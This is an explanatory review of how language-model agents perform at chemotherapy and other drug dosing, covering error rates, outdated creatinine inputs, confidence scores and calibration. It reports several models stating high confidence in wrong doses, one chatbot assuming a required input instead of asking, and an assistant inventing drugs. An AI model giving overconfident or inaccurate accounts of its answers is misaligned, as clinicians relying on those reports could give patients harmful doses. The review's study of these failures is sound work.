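In two test cases that resemble the problem with the old creatinine, the patient description gave one mutation status and the agent's own test gave another. The agent pointed out the conflict and recommended confirming the result. It might do the same with two conflicting creatinine values on a single page, but in a hospital record they could be hundreds of documents apart. Ferber and colleagues name this as a challenge for larger versions. They scored the agent's use of tools, its statements and its citations, but did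 not score doses separately. The review *Precision oncology* found no other study that gave direct evidence for a truly autonomous agent in cancer care.

An AI research assistant from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston has the narrower task of finding approved drugs that target the mutations in a patient's tumour. It combines GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, with a database that experts at the institute keep up to date. Dougherty, in *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist’s Assistant*, reports that it was 93% accurate on about 100 realistic queries from doctors. GPT-4o without the database scored between 85.9% and 89.3% on a different set of questions, the team's own test questions, so the two results do not show how much the database helped.

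When no approved drug existed for a patient, the assistant sometimes invented one. The team reduced these errors by changing a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. Dougherty says the tool is intended only for research. It selects drugs, not doses, so it could suggest a targeted drug for the hypothetical patient but would not help set her carboplatin dose.

The most promising design for calculating doses leaves the arithmetic to ordinary software. Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, connected GPT-4o to 11 calculators whose code anyone can inspect and test, including Cockcroft-Gault and BSA. The language model selects the calculator the user needs, asks for missing values and enters the values. The calculator returns the result, and the chatbot marks it with asterisks so that users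 can tell it from the model's own text.

When users asked in full sentences, GPT-4o alone gave a wrong result in 16.8% of queries, and the version with calculators gave none. When users wrote in medical shorthand, adding calculators reduced wrong results from 18% to 2.4%. The remaining errors all involved a score for blood clots in the lung, for which the model passed the wrong inputs to the calculator. In 2% of the full-sentence queries, the chatbot assumed a value for a required input instead of asking for it.

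The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators reduced wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on OpenAI's GPT models, and from 88% to 16% for agents based on Meta's Llama models. Calculators evidently help weaker models too, but they do not correct every mistake a model makes before the calculation starts.

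Newer agents can also search records and place orders. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that works inside a copy of a hospital record system. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes. The researchers tested it on 574 real emergency cases covering eight diagnoses, including pancreatic cancer. On 311 of those cases, it diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working in the same simulation.

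MIRA requested a physical examination in 97.1% of cases, but least often in pancreatic cancer. Those patients often had earlier scans and other results on file, and the researchers think this is probably why the agent skipped the examination. An agent could also skip a repeat blood test because old results are on file, although MIRA ordered more blood tests than the physicians did.

Hospitals are also reluctant to send patient data to an outside company, and the Heidelberg and Dresden group gave this as a reason GPT-4 was unsuitable for routine care. Several of the same researchers have since turned to agents that run on a hospital's own computers (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026, *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*).

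Medical agents are developing faster than the evidence on how they perform in everyday care. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identified 557 studies of these agents published up to July 2026. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records or small groups of expert graders.

### How often the regimen is wrong

The most detailed comparison of treatment recommendations covers multiple myeloma, a blood cancer for which new drugs arrive quickly. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (2025), Zhai, Bar and colleagues tested five systems on 50 clinical scenarios they had written. Three were general models released in 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other two were Myelo, a chatbot that retrieves information about myeloma, and HopeAI, an agent that collects and combines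 evidence from clinical trials. Three specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Completely accurate | Mostly or completely accurate | Usable without editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopeAI | 31.3% | 82.0% | 25.3% |
| o1-preview | 14.0% | 64.7% | 6.0% |
| Myelo | 8.0% | 58.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 50.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.7% | 48.0% | 4.0% |

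HopeAI scored best, but the specialists judged only 25.3% of its answers ready to use without editing. In 64% of scenarios they did not all agree on whether its answer was ready to use, and their agreement on its accuracy was barely better than chance. Agreement was low partly because most of its scores were high, so a slightly stricter grader could change the statistics a lot. Even so, the 25.3% figure depends heavily on who is grading.

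The results also call for caution because two of the authors work for HopeAI's maker and own shares in it, although the graders had no financial ties to the company. The paper also dates all the answers to June 2024 but gives September 2024 as the release date of o1-preview, so at least one date is wrong. It describes the general models as relying only on their training in one place and as having web search in another. If they had no search, the comparison mainly shows that current information helps.

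Fabrications were uncommon, appearing in 3.3% to 10% of answers depending on the system. More often, a system recommended a real drug in the wrong situation. Several systems suggested belantamab mafodotin, which its maker had withdrawn from the US market. HopeAI, o1-preview and Claude all recommended teclistamab or elranatamab for patients who had not yet had the four earlier lines of treatment that the US approval required. A doctor who does not treat myeloma every week could easily miss such an error. The specialists also noted inaccurate dosing advice from Gemini in one scenario, but the study did not score doses separately.

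The myeloma scenarios were tidy summaries, whereas real notes contain old plans, copied text and provisional diagnoses. Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 on such notes in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*. They first collected 600 answers about 40 patients with breast or pancreatic cancer and sorted the errors into types. They then applied the same classification to 822 answers about 24 patients with prostate cancer, after removing the doctor's assessment and plan from each note.

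GPT-4 made an error in 23.1% of answers. Most were errors of reasoning, not comprehension. Even in the first set, where the model only had to extract information from the note, 27.4% of answers contained an error. Kenaston and colleagues name several types of error after human biases. One of these, anchoring, is giving too much weight to a single piece of information, and it was among the most common errors when the model had to recommend care. An agent that finds "creatinine 0.9, kidney function adequate" in a clinic letter and looks no further would be anchoring.

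Two doctors also rated 487 of the recommendations. Those with a reasoning error scored much lower for their likely effect on the patient and departed from US guidelines more often. This is not very surprising, because faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. More usefully, anchoring and the omission of important information were especially common among the recommendations the doctors rated as potentially harmful. The study had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how often an oncologist reading the same notes would have made the same mistakes.

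Regimen studies are beginning to include other designs. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes a liver cancer system that predicts tumour features from scans, then uses a language model to recommend treatment under Western and Chinese guidelines. In a blinded review of 105 past cases, experts gave the highest scores to the version using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Doctors cannot tell from this ranking how many of the 105 patients would have received the wrong treatment.

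### How often the dose is wrong

Most dosing tests cover the calculations behind a dose, or drugs other than chemotherapy. They are still useful for carboplatin because the agent has to read the same kind of record and often has to estimate kidney function too.

A standard test called MedCalc-Bench gives a model about a thousand short patient descriptions and asks for results from 55 common medical calculators. It accepts any answer within 5% of the correct one. Wang and colleagues removed faulty questions and graded the remaining 940 more strictly. Each step counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

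score = formula × inputs × arithmetic × final answer

When one wrong step makes the whole case count as wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some answers that passed the original test used a wrong formula or input that happened not to change the result much. The same mistake might change the result a great deal for another patient.

The stricter rule also requires accuracy to as many as two decimal places, which is more precision than any oncologist needs for carboplatin. This requirement probably explains little of the fall, since rounding accounted for only 11 of about 2,460 errors by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

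Wang and colleagues then gave the models the correct formula and had them write a short computer program to do the arithmetic. For Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic errors fell by 82.6% and formula errors by 77.5%, but wrong inputs fell by only 21.3%, from 301 to 237. The language model that graded the results agreed with experts on inputs 78.3% of the time, less often than on the other steps, but the gap between 21% and 83% is probably too large for grading errors to explain. Kumar's calculator chatbot showed the same pattern, and in both cases the remaining errors were the kind that would give the invented patient 400 mg.

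In both tests, the user or the question supplied the information. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to hospital work because the model has to find the information itself. Its 118 tasks are set in a database of American hospital records, with added data for the test patients. A doctor might ask how serious a patient's chest pain is without naming a calculator. The model has to decide which calculators apply, write database queries to collect the inputs, and work out the results. It can also search the web and run programs.

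Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, performed best of the 23 models. It chose 66.7% of the right calculators and found 71.1% of the required inputs, but got 33.9% of the results right. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, found 53.1% of the inputs and got 26.7% of the results right. GPT-5 ran a program to do the arithmetic about once in 17 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 ran one almost four times per task.

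Carboplatin dosing should be easier than these figures suggest, because Cockcroft-Gault and Calvert are short, well-known formulas. Many of the tested tasks involve several calculators or complicated scores, and models did worst on scores in neurology and psychiatry. The 71.1% for inputs is more worrying, because a carboplatin dose needs the right creatinine even when the formula is simple.

Training can help a model find the inputs it needs. Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model, which had found only 9.3% of the inputs, to look up the calculator, query the database and run a program every time. It then found 71.1%, the same share as Claude Opus 4.5, but got only 15.0% of the results right. Retrieving the data and using them correctly are evidently separate skills, so a developer has to test both.

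The study closest to the invented patient's situation is about antibiotics. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots for doses for three hypothetical patients with kidney failure. One was a 60 kg woman whose creatinine had doubled from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/dL in a day and who had stopped producing urine. The other two were children on continuous dialysis. The researchers asked the questions between July and September 2025, almost always using free versions, and compared the answers with doses they had agreed on beforehand, based on the literature and their clinical experience.

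On average, the answers scored 63% for agreement with those doses, with partial credit for the right daily amount on a different schedule. The researchers also compared them with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. To test consistency, one researcher asked the same chatbot each question three times. The last column shows the average gap between the highest and lowest daily dose, as a percentage of the lowest.

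| Chatbot | Agreement with the researchers | Agreement with Lexicomp | Gap between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% |
| Claude (a Sonnet model) | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% |

In the worst case, repeated answers for the same unchanged patient differed by 1000%, so the highest daily dose was 11 times the lowest. One correct answer from such a chatbot is weak evidence that the next will be correct. OpenEvidence, which is designed for clinicians and cited real sources every time, did much better, but its repeated answers still differed by 50% on average.

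In the two agreement columns, Claude matched the researchers' doses fairly well but rarely matched Lexicomp's, so its measured accuracy depends heavily on which is used as the answer key. Even experts often recommend a range of doses for these patients, so some of the "errors" are defensible choices, though an elevenfold difference is not.

Some wrong answers came with convincing arithmetic. For a 10 kg child, Claude correctly converted the dialysis rate and used standard equations, but recommended 320 to 400 mg a day of the antibiotic meropenem, less than half the dose the researchers considered right. It also gave an hourly rate ten times the true figure. Hambrick and colleagues worry that a hurried reader will see the equations and trust the dose.

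MIRA's results look far better. A physician checked 468 of its prescriptions for 56 patients and found that 97.6% had the correct numerical dose. None of the 56 patients had a prescription that was unsafe for their kidneys, although with so few patients the true rate could be around 5%. The 468 prescriptions included medicines that patients were already taking at home. For those, the agent mostly had to record an existing dose, which is much easier than working out a new one. The antibiotic questions concerned unusual patients for whom no simple formula exists, and the chatbots had no patient record or verified calculator.

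None of these dose studies tested chemotherapy, and their error rates do not carry over to it. Carboplatin has a standard formula and a stated target, so repeated answers should vary less than they did for antibiotics, especially if the model uses a calculator. Some of the models tested, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also several generations old, and even the best ones in *MedMCP-Calc* date from 2025. Current models are probably better at arithmetic and more likely to use tools.

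Problems with inputs are more likely to carry over, because they come from the patient's record as much as from the model. They are also harder to catch. A pharmacist would immediately notice an elevenfold overdose of carboplatin, but might well miss a dose based on an old creatinine result.

A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could take real records of patients on carboplatin, put an old creatinine result in a clinic letter and a newer one in the laboratory table, and ask an agent several times for the dose. They could then count how often it uses the newer result, how often it points out the change, and how often it recommends repeating the blood test before anyone gives the drug.

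## What a confidence score measures

Suppose an agent finds only the old creatinine result and writes "Carboplatin 400 mg, confidence 94%" for the hypothetical 70-year-old woman. The dose is about a third too high, but the 94% may still be justified. If it is the probability that the agent did the arithmetic correctly, it is slightly too low, because 5 × (55 + 25) is exactly 400. A percentage is meaningful only if it refers to a specific claim that can be true or false, and this one could refer to several.

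### Which event the number refers to

The 94% might be the probability that carboplatin with paclitaxel is a suitable regimen, that the blood results are current, that the dose agrees with a guideline, or that the tumour will shrink. *Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline* (Pastori, Fati and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40% of women who have this regimen before surgery get no objective benefit from it. A sound score for tumour response would therefore often be nearer 60% than 94%, even if the dose were right. The system described in the paper uses a CT scan taken before treatment to estimate whether the tumours will shrink by at least 30% over three cycles. That estimate does not help anyone choose between 400 mg and 302 mg.

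Agreement with past doctors is easy to score because hospital records already show what they prescribed. *HADRec* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends drugs for hospital patients, and counts a drug as correct if a doctor prescribed it during that visit. The system doesn't recommend doses, but a dosing system could learn from old orders in the same way. If the woman's oncologist had ordered 400 mg based on the outdated result, 400 mg would then count as the correct dose.

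A clinician usually wants one number for the whole recommendation. Suppose the probability is 0.97 that the regimen is right, 0.90 that the inputs are correct and current, and 0.99 that the arithmetic is right. If the three kinds of error are independent, the probability that everything is right is:

0.97 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.86

Errors often occur together, but here that makes little difference. With these figures, the probability that the whole recommendation is right ranges from 0.86 (1 − 0.03 − 0.10 − 0.01), if no two errors ever affect the same patient, to 0.90, the probability that the weakest part is right, if the errors overlap as much as possible. It therefore cannot be 94%.

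Over a longer chain of steps, the overlap matters much more. The 66% for the agent's eight steps assumed independence, and the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate the problem with a coin. Two steps each succeed half the time, so multiplying gives 25%. If both succeed on heads, the true figure is 50%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. For two steps the general formula is:

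P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. A developer can estimate it only from past cases where someone checked each step.

The probability for the inputs is the hardest of the three to obtain. A figure of 0.90 is an average over many patients, and the probability should be far lower for someone like the invented patient. Lin and colleagues treat outdated or incomplete search results as a separate source of uncertainty, which cannot be measured by examining the model alone. The software would have to check the date of the patient's result and search for a newer one.

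### How systems produce the number

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the language model to write a percentage, as ordinary text, along with the dose. This takes almost no extra computation and works with any model. But the percentage changes with the wording of the request, and Lin and colleagues report that models favour high, round numbers and can shift them towards what the user seems to prefer.

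Another method uses the probabilities that the model computes for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which is not the probability of the dose. If the model assigns 0.50 to "400 mg" and 0.45 to "Carboplatin 400 mg", neither wording scores above 0.50, although together they give the same dose a probability of 0.95. Longer answers also tend to score lower, because more numbers below 1 are multiplied.

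Developers can avoid both problems by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading the probability of the token "True". They need access to token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. All these probabilities depend on the text given to the model. If that text contains a creatinine of 0.9 and the Calvert formula, the model should assign a high probability to 400 mg.

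Repeated sampling needs no such access. The software asks the same question, say, ten times, and uses the share of answers that agree as the score. It first has to group answers by meaning, so that 400 mg and 402 mg count as the same dose. Some methods then calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how scattered they are:

entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group) × ln(share of answers in group)

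The entropy of ten answers, calculated with natural logarithms, is zero if they are identical and 0.61 if they split seven to three. Wide variation is a useful warning, and it would have exposed the chatbots whose antibiotic doses differed as much as elevenfold when they were asked repeatedly. Agreement is weaker evidence that a dose is right, because every run can make the same mistake. If all ten runs search the same clinic letters, they will all find the old creatinine result and recommend 400 mg, and the agreement score will be 100%.

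A separate model can correct a raw score using past cases in which someone has established whether the output was right. Temperature scaling, a common version, converts the score p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and divides the result by T, the number that best fits the past cases. If T is 2, a raw score of 95% becomes 81% and a raw score of 80% becomes 67%. The correction keeps outputs in the same order, so a bad recommendation that ranked high on raw score still ranks high. A fuller model could also use the age of the creatinine result, which would lower the score for 400 mg. Both kinds of model need past cases that resemble future ones, so a correction fitted at one hospital may not suit another.

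Bayesian dosing already comes with a range. In the busulfan example, the blood samples narrowed the 95% range for clearance from between 5.6 and 18.0 litres an hour to between 5.6 and 10.8, so the right daily dose is probably between 113 and 216 mg. Doing the same for a language model would require probabilities over billions of internal settings, so researchers use substitutes, such as comparing the answers of several slightly different versions of the model. Differences between those answers reflect gaps in what the versions have learned, but will not reveal that a blood result they all received is out of date.

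Conformal prediction builds a range directly from past errors. For GFR, a hospital could take 99 earlier patients with a tracer measurement, calculate the gap between the formula's estimate and the measured value for each, and sort the gaps by size. For a 90% range, it would use the 90th smallest. If that gap is 25 mL/min (an invented figure), the next patient's range is her estimate plus or minus 25 mL/min. At a target AUC of 5, this changes the carboplatin dose by up to 125 mg in either direction.

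The range will contain the true GFR at least 90% of the time, however irregular the errors are, provided the new patients come from the same population as the old ones. The 90% is an average across patients, so the rate could be far lower among those whose kidney function is changing quickly if it is higher among everyone else. Lin and colleagues note that the standard guarantee does not cover AI agents' sequences of steps, in which each step depends on the ones before it.

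The last method counts how often clinicians have overturned similar decisions. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used it to decide whether a change of drugs in multiple myeloma began a new line of therapy, meaning a new stage of treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes each call, and clinicians review some of them. The score starts from how clinicians usually judge that type of change:

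r = (new lines + 1) ÷ (changes reviewed + 2)

The starting probability of an overturned call, π, is 1 − r if the model called a new line and r if it did not. The formula then adds the record for that particular kind of call:

probability of being overturned = (calls overturned + 4π) ÷ (calls reviewed + 4)

Suppose clinicians have reviewed 18 changes of one type and judged 17 of them to be new lines, so r is 0.90. The model called a new line in 16 of the 18, and clinicians overturned one of those calls. The probability that they will overturn the next such call is (1 + 0.4) ÷ 20, or 0.07, so its confidence is 93%. The model made the opposite call for the other two changes, and clinicians overturned it both times, so the next opposite call gets a confidence of 7%. The starting value largely determines the confidence when there are few reviews, but its influence shrinks as reviews accumulate.

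Oni and colleagues tested the method in simulations using the records of 136 patients. Clinicians reviewed the patients with the lowest confidence first, until no more than 5% of the group had an unreviewed error. They had to review 44.6% of patients, compared with 62.2% when the model's stated confidence set the order and 81.9% when the order was random. They would have had to review 29.8% if they had known exactly which patients had errors.

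The event here is agreement with clinicians on a research label, which is very different from choosing a dose. A hospital could still keep a similar count of how often pharmacists changed the AI's carboplatin proposals after a patient's creatinine had risen. A confidence score based on that count would be only as reliable as the pharmacists' checks, because if they missed an outdated creatinine result, the proposed dose would be counted as correct.

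### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. Of all the outputs with a score of 90%, 90% should prove right. Nobody can test this on a single recommendation, so researchers collect many, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with the share that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

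ECE = Σ (share of outputs in group) × |share right − average score|

Take 100 dose recommendations. The software gave 60 of them a score of 95%, and 51 of those (85%) were right. It gave the other 40 a score of 80%, and 30 of those (75%) were right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points:

ECE = 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.08

The ECE can depend heavily on the grouping. If 38 of the 40 had been right instead of 30, the scores would have been too high in one group and too low in the other, and the ECE would be 0.12. With the same results but all 100 in a single group, the average score and the share right would both be 89%, and the ECE would be zero.

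The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the score, as a fraction, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total before averaging, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The Brier score for the 100 recommendations is 0.159.

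A score can be well calibrated without being useful. In the example, 81 of the 100 recommendations were right, so software that gave every recommendation a score of 81% would be perfectly calibrated. But a pharmacist with time to examine only 20 closely could not use the score to choose them. The table compares this constant score with three others for the same number of right answers.

| Score | ECE | Brier score |
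|---|---|---|
| 95% for 60 outputs, 80% for 40 | 0.08 | 0.159 |
| 81% for every output | 0 | 0.154 |
| 85% for the same 60, 75% for the same 40 | 0 | 0.152 |
| 97.5% for 80 outputs (78 right), 15% for 20 (3 right) | 0 | 0.045 |

With the last score, the pharmacist would examine the 20 doubtful outputs and find 17 of the 19 errors. The last score and the constant score have the same ECE, but the last score has a better Brier score, which also depends on how well right outputs are separated from wrong ones. The Brier score is still an imperfect guide. It is better for the constant score than for the original score in the first row, which separated the outputs slightly but was too confident.

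The Brier score also depends on how common the event is. On records from an American hospital, HADRec has an ECE of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.06. If doctors prescribed about 6% of the drugs on a list, giving every drug a score of 6% would produce the same Brier score and an ECE of zero. Calibration figures this good therefore don't show on their own that HADRec's scores are more informative than a constant 6%. They presumably are, because HADRec also chose drugs more accurately than earlier systems.

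Small test sets are a further problem. Pastori and colleagues checked their predictions of tumour response on 54 patients.

| Average predicted probability of response | Patients | Share who responded |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 9 | 33% |
| 31% | 18 | 50% |
| 49% | 12 | 75% |
| 74% | 8 | 75% |
| 87% | 7 | 100% |

More patients responded than the system predicted, and the figures give an ECE of about 0.17. But the 33% in the first row is only three of nine patients, and one more or one fewer response would make it 44% or 22%. The choice of patients may also explain part of the gap. Half of the 226 patients used to develop the system responded to treatment, compared with 63% of the test patients, so its predictions would tend to be too low for the test group. At a hospital where fewer patients respond, the same system's predictions could be too high.

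Studies of medical agents still don't always test calibration. Fan and colleagues found that these studies evaluate uncertainty less consistently than task performance.

### A range for the dose

A dose can be wrong by a little or a lot, so a "94% chance of being right" depends on how large an error still counts as right. A prediction interval avoids this problem by giving a range of doses instead.

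Janowitz and colleagues' 2017 model estimates kidney function with a 95% interval. They developed and tested it on 2,582 people with cancer whose glomerular filtration rate (GFR) had been measured with a tracer. The model uses age, sex, body surface area and the logarithm of creatinine to predict the square root of GFR, because errors on that scale are about equally large at every level of kidney function. In the 494 patients held back for testing, 24 measurements (4.9%) fell outside their 95% intervals, close to the expected 5%.

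The model's typical error, 15 mL/min, is enough to approximate the interval well. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% of measurements lie within 1.96 times that figure, or about 29.4 mL/min, of the model's estimate. For a target AUC of 5, the dose is therefore uncertain by 5 × 29.4, or 147 mg, either way. The median patient in the study had a GFR of 81 mL/min and would receive 530 mg, but the dose that would actually produce an AUC of 5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 380 to 680 mg.

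For people with weaker kidneys the interval is narrower, and the square-root scale shows by how much. At a GFR of 81, an error of 15 mL/min corresponds to 15 ÷ (2 × √81), or about 0.83, on that scale. The interval is therefore roughly:

GFR between (√estimate − 1.63)² and (√estimate + 1.63)²

If the model gave the invented patient the same GFR estimates as Cockcroft-Gault, her intervals would be as follows.

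| Creatinine result | Estimated GFR | 95% interval for GFR | Dose | 95% interval for dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 mg/dL, three weeks old | 55 mL/min | 34–82 mL/min | 400 mg | 290–540 mg |
| 1.4 mg/dL, today | 35 mL/min | 19–58 mL/min | 302 mg | 220–410 mg |

The interval from the old result looks ordinary and would not alert a checker. Today's interval barely includes 400 mg, and on these figures there is about a 4% chance that the right dose for her is 400 mg or more. The true chance may be lower, because the calculation assumes that her creatinine is steady. The patients in the study had their creatinine tested within 30 days of the tracer measurement, typically six days apart, so the intervals allow for some change between tests, but not for a jump from 0.9 to 1.4.

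Under the same approximation, software could truthfully display very different confidence scores for a dose of 302 mg, depending on the permitted error. The probability that this dose is within 20% of the right one is about 78%. It falls to about 46% for a margin of 10%, and to about 24% for 5%, the margin that MedCalc-Bench allows.

Janowitz and colleagues used 20% as the limit for a clinically relevant error, but smaller errors may matter too. *Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity* (Caires, Costalonga and Costa e Silva, 2026) describes a study of 292 patients in Boston. Some had received doses more than 15% higher than an equation using creatinine and cystatin C would have given. These patients had severe platelet shortages at about 3.5 times the rate of the others, although the 95% confidence interval was wide (1.01 to 11.8).

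An interval can also show when a better test is worthwhile. Doctors are cautious with cisplatin, a related drug that damages the kidneys, when GFR is below 50 mL/min. Of the 494 test patients, 58 had a measured GFR below that level. The model's best estimate identified 31 of them, whereas the 95% interval included 50 for 54 of them. The interval also included 50 for 158 of the other 436 patients, which is a large number of false alarms. Measuring GFR in everyone whose interval includes 50 would be expensive, but it would catch many patients whom the best estimate misses.

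How well the interval works elsewhere depends partly on the laboratory. *Multicenter Validation of the CamGFR Model for Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (Williams, Connell and colleagues, 2019) tested the model at seven centres and found a typical error of 17.3 mL/min, with accuracy that varied between centres. With errors of that size, about 9% of patients would fall outside an interval of ±29 mL/min, rather than the stated 5%. The likely reason is that laboratories measured creatinine differently. *CamGFR v2* (Williams, Flint and colleagues, 2021) compared standardised with older measurements and found that the standardised values were 13.8% lower in Cambridge and 19.3% lower in Manchester. The 2017 model would therefore tend to overestimate GFR from a standardised result and recommend too much carboplatin. The 2021 version accepts both kinds of result.

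All these intervals cover only the uncertainty in GFR. The Calvert formula, which came from a study of 31 patients, adds its own errors. Caires and colleagues describe French research that compared predicted and measured carboplatin clearance in 491 patients. Even with the best GFR equation, which used both creatinine and cystatin C, the Calvert formula was off by more than 20% in 23% of patients. With Cockcroft-Gault, that share rose to 34%. An interval for the invented patient's dose that included the formula's errors would therefore be wider than 220 to 410 mg.

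## Overconfidence in dosing: evidence, consequences and remedies

A system is overconfident when its confidence scores are higher than the share of its outputs that prove right. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this for chemotherapy doses proposed by language models. The closest evidence, on two over-the-counter painkillers, shows severe overconfidence even though the packet gives the dosing rules.

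### Painkiller doses

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DoseBench, a test of 230 questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen) and ibuprofen. Most come from Reddit, where people ask, for example, whether they can take another tablet yet. Two annotators labelled each question using American package directions, classing 74 doses as permitted, 114 as prohibited and 42 as ambiguous. The ambiguous questions either left out essential information, such as the time of the last dose, or called for clinical judgement.

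Eight models answered every question five times, and the researchers counted each model's most common answer. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10, shown here as a percentage. The last column is the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Correct | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous cases recognised | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
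| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 60.1% | 58.3% | 0.313 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% | 78.7% | 66.4% | 0.237 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% | 88.9% | 84.5% | 0.292 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 0.405 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% | 81.9% | 80.7% | 0.325 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 0.332 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 87.2% | 77.9% | 0.234 |
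| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% | 92.1% | 86.4% | 0.346 |

Even the best model did only modestly better than answering "no" to everything, which would have scored 49.6%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. A model can also have a low rate of false approvals because it often avoids a definite answer. GPT-5.6-terra approved few prohibited doses, but it rejected only 48.2% of them and called most of the rest ambiguous.

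For seven of the eight models, nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence. GPT-5.6-terra's average confidence was about 89%, but it was right about 55% of the time. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, whose average confidence of about 59% was close to its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.313 because its confidence in each answer had little connection with whether the answer was right.

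The scores would do little to help find the errors, because average confidence was only 1 to 12 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected a single 1,500 mg dose of paracetamol, with a confidence of 9 out of 10, but approved 2,000 mg twice a day with the same confidence. In its explanation, it covered the daily total of 4,000 mg but overlooked the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

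Kousar and colleagues measured confidence a second way for the five models with downloadable weights. They prompted each model for a single letter meaning yes, no or ambiguous, and read the probability assigned to the chosen letter. The ECE ranged from 0.331 to 0.450 and was higher for every model than the ECE for stated confidence. Even when the chosen letter was wrong, its average probability was between 81% and 95%.

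Today's strongest models would probably do better, because the five downloadable models tested are small and date from 2024. The researchers also ran the two newest models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Some false approvals may reflect disagreement about dose limits, since the test uses a limit of 3,000 mg a day for Extra Strength Tylenol, although the general limit for paracetamol is 4,000 mg. But when the researchers gave the models the package directions, the median change in false approvals was zero, so ignorance of the limits cannot explain most of them.

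### Other medical and factual questions

Evidence on prescription doses is more limited. In Hambrick and colleagues' kidney-failure study, only 37% of the antibiotic answers expressed any uncertainty. The remaining measurements don't concern dosing, but they help show when overconfidence arises.

*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Google's MedGemma answered 70.5% correctly on the easiest set and 23.8% on the hardest, while its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.146 to 0.656. These figures imply that its average confidence stayed at roughly 85–90% while its accuracy fell by two thirds.

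A model can also be fairly well calibrated on one medical task and badly calibrated on another. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in DoseBench. Before any special training, the model's ECE was 0.069 when it chose among four abdominal diseases for real hospital patients, compared with 0.313 for painkiller doses. The two studies differ in too many ways to show what caused the gap, but a hospital should not treat good calibration in diagnosis as evidence of good calibration in dosing.

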